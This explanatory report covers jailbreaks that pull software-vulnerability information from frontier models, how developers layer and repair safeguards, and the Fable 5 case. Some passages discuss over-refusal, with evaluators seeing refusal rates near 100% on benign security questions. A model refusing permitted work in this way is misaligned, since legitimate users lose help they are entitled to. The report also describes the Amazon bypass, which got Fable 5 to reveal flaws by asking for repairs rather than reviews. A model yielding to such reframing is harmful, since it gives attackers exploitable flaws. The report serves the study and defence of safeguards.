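# Jailbreaks that extract software vulnerability information from AI models, and how developers repair the safeguards

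## How models come to hold vulnerability information, and what guards it

Frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, can read a program's source code and point out mistakes that would let an intruder in. Anthropic and OpenAI, which build such models, restrict this ability because attackers want the same information as the people who repair programs. Testers and users sometimes find jailbreaks, or bypasses, which are ways of prompting a model that get past the restrictions. A developer that learns of one has to reproduce it, judge how much harm it could do, change the restrictions and check that the change works.

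### Vulnerabilities, exploits and software patches

Suppose a public library's website lists a member's loans when someone types in the member's card number, but never checks that the card belongs to the person typing. That oversight is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. A small program that ran through card numbers and saved every member's loans would be an exploit, which is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. The library repairs the site by changing the program to ask for a PIN as well, and this change is a software patch.

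Somebody has to notice the missing check before anyone can write a patch or an exploit, and the note that a helpful member sends to the library would be just as useful to a snoop. Security workers call this kind of knowledge dual use because it helps both defenders and attackers. Other libraries may run the same software, so even the patch can help an attacker, who can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed, then try to exploit the flaw at libraries that have not updated yet. In explaining the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or a security patch.

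Security professionals have long favoured finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly, because they believe defenders gain more from knowing what to repair than attackers gain from the same reports. Responsible disclosure usually means first telling the people who can fix the flaw. A model that answers anyone who asks does not ensure that those people hear first, which is one reason the argument for disclosure does not settle what a model should be allowed to do.

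### Published flaws and newly found ones

A model can repeat published information about software vulnerabilities, and it can find vulnerabilities itself in code that a user shows it.

Models learn published facts about vulnerabilities through training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a family of models from July 2026, both list public internet material among the training data. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Public internet material includes descriptions of old flaws, so a model can explain a famous one much as a textbook would. Anthropic counts questions about historical vulnerabilities as benign. If a model refused to answer them, an attacker would need little more than a web search to find the same information.

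Developers now worry about newly found flaws. Information about such a flaw does not exist, even in the model, until the model works through the code. A developer therefore cannot remove it by deleting documents from the training data. The skill of finding flaws is also hard to separate from the skill that customers pay for, since noticing that a program fails to check something is ordinary debugging. In Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code in one day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A model that can follow that much code can presumably also find flaws in it.

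This ability has grown within months. In July, OpenAI reported that the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by themselves. It concluded that the models were better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them, which favoured defenders, but warned that this advantage might shrink. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with suitable tools and access it can discover previously unknown flaws and develop new exploits for them, against many well-defended systems and without step-by-step human direction. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at the highest level of its cybersecurity risk scale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes a comparable claim about Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted twin of Fable 5,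 rating it better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

How dangerous it is for a model to reveal a newly found flaw depends largely on whether other widely available models would find it too. Anthropic uses this test across the four categories into which it sorts security requests. It let a later version, Fable 5.1, look for vulnerabilities in source code, so the rules for Fable 5 reflect its policy in mid-2026 rather than its present policy.

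### Layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model from giving harmful help. Developers use several at once because they expect each one to fail sometimes. Security engineers call this practice defence in depth.

One layer of protection comes from training the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, including disguised ones. This layer needs no other system to work. To test it alone, OpenAI runs one of its jailbreak evaluations with the full set of production safeguards removed, so a poor score there does not necessarily mean that the public would get harmful answers.

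Safety classifiers are automated systems, separate from the main model and smaller than it, that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Some developers have another model answer when a classifier blocks the main one. For Fable 5, that model is the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified of the switch. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, which are called false positives. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

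Account monitoring covers many requests over time, because a request that looks innocent by itself may look suspicious as the fiftieth in a row. OpenAI sends accounts that cross set risk thresholds to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human one. Repeated attempts to chain exploits together are one sign it looks for. OpenAI may then block the account's requests more strictly, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the account. For models at the level of Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Much of this work happens after the model has answered, so it can stop an attacker from continuing but can't recover information the attacker already has.

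The remaining layer is restricted access, where the developer reserves the most sensitive abilities for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives its members looser limits on defensive work, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to the model's advanced security abilities first and to widen access later.

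Stacking safeguards helps only to the extent that they fail on different requests. In a hypothetical case where a model's trained refusals and a classifier each miss one harmful request in ten, independently of each other, about one in a hundred gets past both. If the same disguise gets requests past both, the figure stays at one in ten and the classifier adds nothing. For biological requests, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two do not share weaknesses.

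One layer of safeguards can also hide a fault in another. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, examined OpenAI's newest model before its release, both with and without its classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, without classifiers, rarely refused a set of requests about evading safety screening. Earlier models had refused even without classifiers. Versions with all safeguards in place always refused, so an ordinary user would not have noticed that the trained refusal was mostly missing. Testing the layers separately revealed the fault, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the set. The case concerns biology, but the same reasoning applies to software vulnerabilities.

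### What a jailbreak is, and what it is not

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a forbidden answer from the model. Prompt injection is an attack by an outsider, who plants instructions in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page or a tool's output, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. OpenAI measures the two separately, but its terms overlap. In the "direct prompt injection" tests it added in August 2026, the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, which is close to a jailbreak. Readers of a robustness figure should therefore check whether the attacker was the user or an outsider.

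A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. Getting a model to reveal it may embarrass a company that wanted the text kept private, but it doesn't help anyone carry out an attack. Anthropic excludes such leaks from its reporting scheme for security jailbreaks and publishes its own system prompts.

After a jailbreak, the model is still on the developer's servers, and the developer can still change the safeguards around it. Breaking into the developer's computers is a different kind of attack, in which the intruder may take customer data or the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. OpenAI defends against such breaches as any company with secrets does, with measures such as access controls and staff who watch for intrusions. A thief who held the weights could run the model on other machines without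 the developer's classifiers and account monitoring, and later improvements to those safeguards would not help.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of restricted requests without the attacker having to redesign it for each one.

OpenAI worries mainly about universal jailbreaks. It reasons that useful help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attacker's effort would rise exponentially if every exchange needed its own jailbreak. A universal jailbreak removes that need. For example, the UK AI Security Institute has a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps. (GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, although the simulation is simpler and smaller than a real company's network.) If each step needed a new jailbreak that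 worked 90% of the time, the chance of completing all 32 steps without a failed jailbreak would be 0.9 to the power of 32, or about 3%. An attacker can improve those odds by retrying failed steps, but each retry takes time and may leave another warning sign on the account.

This argument fits long attacks better than single answers. One reply that identifies a serious, unknown flaw in software used worldwide could do damage by itself, however narrow the jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks accounts for this by allowing assessors to raise the grade for one especially severe output, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

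Developers also define "universal" differently. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or surrounding software that lets a user use the model as if it had no safeguards. OpenAI requires success across many prohibited requests, and the first threshold it set for outside testers was harmful output on multiple examples. A technique could meet that threshold and still fall well short of Anthropic's definition. A statement that testers found no universal jailbreak is therefore of little use unless readers know which definition the testers used and how long they looked.

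OpenAI thinks every model probably has some jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks preventing them all is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. On that view, account monitoring and quick repair are as much a part of the defence as the classifiers.

### Who does the testing

Developers build the models and their safeguards, and only they can change them. Outside testers include specialist firms under contract and independent researchers who report what they find, sometimes for a reward. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the abilities and safeguards of frontier models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Its American counterpart, the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic revised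 them.

### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model. They have identical weights, and Anthropic calls them two configurations. Fable 5 went on general release on June 9, 2026 with strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, went only to vetted partners, at first those in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software. (Both were offline for part of June, after the US government placed them under export controls.)

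Fable 5's classifiers hand the security tasks they detect to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scores near that older model on security tests. Fable 5 still has the stronger ability, but the classifiers restrict access to it. A broad enough bypass would give the public the ability Anthropic meant only for the partners, so a reported bypass should be judged by how much of Mythos 5's ability it exposed.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) again describes the two as sharing one underlying model, with Mythos open to organisations that pass a verification programme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that the two differ mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

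Those two are Anthropic's strongest models as of December 2026. OpenAI's is GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released on November 17 and which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the company's new frontier model. Test results for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 describe systems from June and July 2026, so they should be applied to current models with caution. For example, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is also more capable, so a successful bypass could give an attacker more.

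## Deciding which security requests a model should refuse

Suppose a model reads the code of the library website described earlier and replies that the site never checks who owns a card number. That reply is a safeguard failure only if the developer meant to block it, and a developer may choose to let its public model point out simple mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published what they want their models to refuse, and their policies differ.

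### Anthropic's four categories

After Fable 5 came back online in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of the security tasks that the model's classifiers should and should not block, grouped into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a company's systems to test its defences; writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
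| Low-risk dual use | Listing the systems an organisation exposes to the internet; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging; asking about a historical vulnerability | Allow |

Anthropic regards every security skill as dual use to some degree, and it prohibits tasks that would help attackers far more than defenders. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is a clear case. Anthropic also prohibits some tasks that are routine in defence. For example, defenders regularly practise evading detection software, but Anthropic prohibits help with this because it can do great harm and is common in real attacks.

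High-risk dual use covers much of security professionals' daily work. For example, companies ask penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Because testers imitate attackers, their requests for help from a model look like attackers' requests. Anthropic chose to block both kinds of requests on Fable 5 for now.

The list does not cover some misuse, such as scams that involve no malware, cheating in games and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these activities, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. Someone who gets Fable 5 to write a scam letter may have found a real problem, but has not bypassed the model's security safeguards.

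### Comparing a model's findings with those of other models

Finding vulnerabilities can be either high-risk or low-risk dual use, depending on uplift, which is the capability an attacker gains from the model beyond the tools already available. Anthropic wants to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. If many such models can find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find and repair it too, because refusing would slow down defenders while an attacker could use another model. Anthropic also wants to block the discovery of very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify, and it blocks the automatic writing of exploits.

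Under this rule, the set of requests Fable 5 should refuse changes as other tools improve, even if Fable 5 stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. By its account, a model that revealed the flaw then would have given attackers something no other tool could supply, while a model that reveals it today only repeats what every security scanner detects.

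A model's findings can be dangerous even when they give little uplift over an older model. Irregular, a company that assesses AI models for offensive security skills, had GPT-5.6 Sol look for unknown flaws in current software and hardware. According to OpenAI, Sol found serious flaws in widely used systems, but the older GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe ones. Finding those therefore gave little or no uplift over GPT-5.5. An attacker who learned of one before the software's maker fixed it could still have done a lot of damage.

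The rule is also hard for a classifier to apply in real time. When a user submits code and asks for its flaws, nobody yet knows what the model will find or whether other models would find it too. Anthropic's classifiers can process answers as well as requests, but they would still have to estimate how hard a flaw was to spot. Anthropic can compare models directly only afterwards, by giving them the same code. It did so when Amazon researchers reported a bypass of Fable 5, and weaker models found the same flaws.

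Even then, the result depends on how the developer sets up the comparison. A weaker model might find a flaw once in a hundred attempts, and Anthropic does not say how many attempts count as "easily". Nor does it say whether to count a rival model that can find the flaw but whose safeguards would normally stop it from answering. Anyone checking a developer's claim of low uplift should ask which models the developer tried, how often each succeeded, and whether an ordinary user could have got the same answer from them.

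Another difficulty is that the rule ties Anthropic's limits to its competitors' decisions. Once one company gives the public a better tool for finding flaws, the flaws it can find no longer count as high-uplift, and every developer that follows the rule can loosen its limits. They could all end up permitting a great deal that none of them has judged safe. On the other hand, one company's refusal achieves little when attackers can use a different model, especially one whose weights anyone can download. The rule seems sound as a guide to what a refusal can accomplish, but a developer can't use it to judge whether the overall level of risk is acceptable.

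### The safety margin

No classifier sorts requests perfectly, so developers have to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin.

In a hypothetical example, a developer receives 10,000 security requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, its classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 200 of the harmless ones. With a wider margin, it blocks 95 of the harmful requests and 1,200 of the harmless ones. The wider margin therefore blocks five more harmful requests and 1,000 more harmless ones, or 200 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That may be worthwhile if one missed request could expose a serious flaw in software used worldwide, but it may not be if the missed requests would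 mostly have produced material that attackers can find with a web search.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. It expected the extra false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. The margin overlaps considerably with low-risk dual use, so Anthropic blocks a large share of requests that it does not find very worrying. Fallback to Opus 4.8 reduces the effect on users, who may still get a useful answer because Opus 4.8 may well be able to find a flaw that other models can find.

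Many jailbreaks get only a little way past a classifier. If the classifier has a wide margin, meaning that it starts blocking well before requests become dangerous, these jailbreaks may yield only harmless answers that it would normally have blocked. The safeguard has then failed to work as designed, but the attacker has gained nothing of value.

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was of this minor kind. Anthropic both sets the margin and decides which reports fall inside it, and a wider margin lets it describe more bypasses as minor. Its explanation is more convincing when outsiders can see the model's answers or confirm that weaker models give the same ones.

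### What the safeguards cost at Fable 5's launch

Independent evaluators immediately noticed that Fable 5 would not answer some of their test questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), from the AI newsletter The Batch, collected their results. In Anthropic's own applications, Opus 4.8 automatically answered requests that the classifiers flagged. Most evaluators instead used the programming interface, which refused flagged requests unless the evaluator had switched on this fallback.

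The rates varied a great deal with the questions:

- Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, which combines ten tests. Most of the affected questions were about science.
- On Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks.
- Vals AI, another evaluator, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

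These figures are consistent with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic counted sessions of ordinary users, most of whom presumably never ask about security or biology, while the evaluators counted test tasks. The classifiers also screened for biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models, so the 8% and 35% figures do not measure the security policy alone.

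Fable 5 was supposed to answer benign security questions, so Vals AI's figure of a refusal rate near 100% suggests either that the margin covered many of them or that the test contained few. The Batch does not describe the questions, so it is unclear how many refusals were false positives. Either way, a security professional who relied on Fable 5 for work resembling those tests would have got almost nothing from it.

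In Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when it fell back to Opus 4.8 for questions it refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and its rank fell from 2nd to 94th. Its overall Vals index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average over many subjects can hide a large drop in one of them.

Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the longer tasks of Agents' Last Exam that it completed alone, and 17.6% of those in which the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

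Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded these switches in a separate log entry rather than in the text of the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had replied. A jailbreak tester who doesn't check the logs may attribute an Opus 4.8 answer to Fable 5 and report a bypass when the safeguard worked.

The launch figures are for Fable 5 in June 2026. Before the model returned, Anthropic added a classifier that flagged harmless coding requests even more often.

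### OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.6

OpenAI decides which security requests its models should refuse mainly by who directs the work and on what scale. Its policy for GPT-5.6 permits security education, debugging and human-led searches for vulnerabilities in code. It prohibits malicious work, such as developing and spreading advanced malware. It also prohibits some dual-use research that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, including long vulnerability research that the model does on its own and attacks that chain exploits against other people's live systems.

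OpenAI permitted this much because it judged that its models still helped defenders more than attackers, but the models were quickly getting better at long, independent searches. In one internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol researched widely used, well-defended software for several days and produced credible leads, although it never completed a full exploit. OpenAI was concerned that moderately skilled people with little money could use such a model to attack many poorly defended targets, far more than they could if they had to direct every step.

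The two companies can therefore treat the same work in opposite ways. If a user asks about one piece of code and the model spots a flaw that no other model could find, Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 classes the answer as high-risk. OpenAI's policy would generally allow it, because a person led the search. If a model spends days searching hundreds of programs and finds only flaws that weaker models would also find, Anthropic's rule classes the result as low-risk dual use, while OpenAI restricts the whole activity for ordinary users.

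OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce than Anthropic's because its systems can observe how long a model has worked and how many programs it has searched, and they need no up-to-date comparison with competitors. But a single answer can reveal a serious flaw, and patient attackers can stay below any limit on scale by directing more of the work themselves. Account monitoring helps against patient attackers, since OpenAI treats repeated attempts at large-scale vulnerability research as a warning sign, but it does little about single answers. Anthropic's rule follows the harm more closely, but a classifier has to guess the fact the rule depends on.

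OpenAI also states that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Determining whether the safeguards became more accurate or only stricter would require knowing how much of the additional blocked activity was harmless. OpenAI calls its approach deliberately conservative and acknowledges that it causes friction for legitimate users. Those users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI also reports that, in offline tests, the automated system that makes the final blocking decision performed about as well as the one on GPT-5.5. Greater strictness therefore probably explains part of the increase, although Sol also has a new kind of classifier that monitors the model's internal activity as the model generates text.

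On deliberately difficult test cases, Sol's monitoring system flagged 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases it should have caught, compared with 94.8% in biology, probably because harmful and legitimate security work look so much alike. On these hard cases, OpenAI's monitors were noticeably less strict than its written policy, though this doesn't count the refusals trained into the model itself.

### Three requests, and what the text leaves out

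A student's question about how a famous old flaw worked is the easiest request to classify. Both companies allow it without needing to know who is asking. The answer changes if the student then asks for a working exploit. Anthropic classifies exploit writing as high-risk dual use even for old flaws, because attackers can still use them against anyone who has not installed the patch.

In the next case, a programmer asks for help repairing her own code, which both companies want to allow. Anthropic's benign category covers secure coding and repairs to simple or already identified flaws. If she asks the model to look for anything wrong and repair it, the model has to find the flaws first, so the uplift rule applies. The request also doesn't show that the code is hers, and a repair can help an attacker too. Developers accept this risk for ordinary flaws because blocking all such requests would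 make the model nearly useless for programming.

The hardest request to decide on is a search for vulnerabilities in a large, unfamiliar codebase. OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 restricts long searches that the model runs on its own but permits smaller ones led by a person. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 depends on what the search would find. Neither approach distinguishes a security firm hired by the software's maker from a criminal group that has downloaded the same code, because their requests could be identical.

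Whether a model should help with these tasks has to depend on authorisation. Anthropic describes the deciding question for all high-risk dual use as "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Users can say in the prompt that the owner has given permission, but attackers can lie about this. Trusting such claims would make the safeguard easy to bypass, while ignoring them means refusing honest professionals. Anthropic took the cautious course with Fable 5 and blocked these tasks for everyone.

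OpenAI bases the decision on the user's account rather than the text of the request. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, it gives vetted users extra help in authorised environments, for example in confirming that a reported flaw is real. But an identity check does not establish that a system's owner has agreed to a test. Intent is even harder to verify, and OpenAI has to infer it from the account's activity over time.

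### How the limits have changed since July 2026

Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has made its limits depend more on who the user is. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August the company divided its Daybreak security programme into two tiers, Blue and Red, and introduced a version of GPT-5.6 for authorised vulnerability research, available only to approved users.

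OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI's systems flag as potentially high-risk. Two people may now send Astra the same words and properly receive different answers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, for the general public, Astra reviews code for security and writes patches but refuses to produce proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that prove a flaw is real. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a separate model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws within a scope that researchers set.

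The boundary moved again later that month with GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI said it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. OpenAI presumably made the boundaries stricter so that extra refusals would compensate for the weaker resistance, much as Anthropic uses its safety margin.

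Testers should judge a model by the rules in force for the exact version they used. Anthropic loosened its July rules on code searches for Fable 5.1, so testers should not use the July list to judge Fable 5.2. For OpenAI's models, they also need to record the account's level of access. For example, a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable would count as a safeguard failure if it came from the public version of GPT-6 Astra, but as normal use if a vetted researcher got it from GPT-6 Cyber within the agreed scope.

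## The Claude Fable 5 case, from Amazon's report to the model's return

Researchers at Amazon found a way around part of Fable 5's security safeguards within days of the model's release on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for all users. Anthropic began restoring Mythos 5 to selected organisations after June 26. The government withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new safety classifier.

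This is the best-documented case of its kind, but the public record is incomplete. Amazon's report is not public. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the government had not published its order to Anthropic or the reason and legal basis for it. Reporters have since seen the order, which contains no explanation of the danger. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic, one outside expert who read the report, and unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

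### From Amazon's tests to the shutdown

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said Anthropic had also told the government about the release several times and received no objection.

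Amazon ran its own tests after the release. It is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first companies to receive Mythos through Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic of its researchers' finding. The government learned of it on June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was worried about the security abilities of every frontier model, including those of Anthropic's competitors. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

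The two sides disagree about what happened on June 12. An administration official said the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and described the problem only as a national security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic disputed this, saying the company never refused to resolve the issue (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

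Anthropic could hardly have retrained and tested a classifier in 90 minutes, and it did not announce the repair until 18 days later. If the deadline was as short as the company's source described, Anthropic's realistic choices were to withdraw Fable 5 or to make the existing classifiers block far more requests.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's own foreign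 employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

### What Fable 5 produced

Fable 5 refused to review code for security flaws but helped when the researchers asked it to repair the code. Repairing code can reveal much the same information as reviewing it.

Published descriptions of the output differ. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, read Amazon's report after Anthropic sent it to her for her opinion. She described the output in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. People familiar with Amazon's concerns briefly described it in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic described it twice, on the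 night of the shutdown and when it announced the model's return.

| Source | Flaws involved | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 12 | A small number of minor, previously known flaws | Repairs requested; no exploit code mentioned |
| Luta Security (Moussouris), June 15 | Publicly known flaws in open-source code, and flaws the researchers had planted in new code | Scripts for testing software patches |
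| People familiar with Amazon's concerns, in Axios, June 16 | Not described | "Proofs of concept" |
| Anthropic, June 30 | A number of flaws | In one case, code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw |

Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same code. A script that tests a patch usually has to attempt what the patch is meant to prevent. For the library website described earlier, a test could enter another member's card number and check that no loans appear. On an unpatched site, the same script would display that member's loans. It would be reasonable for a programmer to call this script a test and for a security official to call it an exploit. Readers would need to see the report to know whether Fable 5's output was of this kind, and how much work an attacker would have needed to turn it into a usable tool.

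The choice of word affects how the finding fits Anthropic's rules, which class exploit writing as high-risk dual use and simple repairs as benign. On June 30 Anthropic wrote that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work. That matches Moussouris's description well but is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, in the same announcement, that one answer demonstrated an exploit. In its first statement the company had mentioned finding and repairing flaws but not exploit code, so anyone relying on that statement would have underestimated what Amazon reported.

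### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main evidence that the bypass was minor is a comparison with less capable models. It found that many of them could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it named Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. For the single exploit demonstration, every model it tested could produce the same result:

- from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
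- from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7

Kimi K2.7 is probably the most important model on the list because it is open, so neither Anthropic nor the US government can withdraw it from use. Anthropic had also said on June 12 that other public models found the flaws without any bypass. An attacker who wanted information about these flaws would have had no reason to jailbreak Fable 5.

The comparison is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report was of little use to attackers. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a test on flaws that many models can find does not measure what Fable 5 can do beyond the others. A more worrying possibility is that the same technique would have revealed flaws that the weaker models miss if it had been applied to difficult code. Anthropic stated that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos, but it did not describe a test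 on harder code.

The technique may have been of limited use to attackers. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who spoke with technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). He said that Amazon did not claim otherwise, and that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so that difference depends entirely on Fable 5's remaining safeguards.

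According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers gave their code to Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model. Their report may therefore directly show how much of Mythos's ability the bypass released, which would be more informative than a list of models that passed an easy test.

### What worried the government

In his letter, Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions but cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials told Anthropic that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic's reply that other models could do the same did not persuade the officials. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

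The official was therefore judging the model's full ability, while Anthropic was judging what the bypass had released so far. A government that expects attackers to improve on a technique has some reason to consider the model's full ability. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the administration reasoned similarly, arguing that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. The same argument would apply to any sufficiently capable model with an imperfect safeguard, and Anthropic warned that such a standard would halt new releases across the industry.

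The bypass was probably not the only cause of the order. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting by The Washington Post that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. This history would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Getting past Fable 5's classifiers does not give anyone access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners.

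Officials also complained about how Anthropic had responded. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic may have judged the severity correctly and still handled the report badly. It could have started fixing the problem, or offered to restrict access temporarily, while arguing that the finding was minor. The two sides dispute whether it did so before the order arrived.

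Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, gave the fullest later account. S&P Global (2026) reported in July on his testimony to a House committee. He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. No other department formally reviewed the decision, and Kessler said that this type of letter did not require such a review. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of another part of the department and named CAISI.

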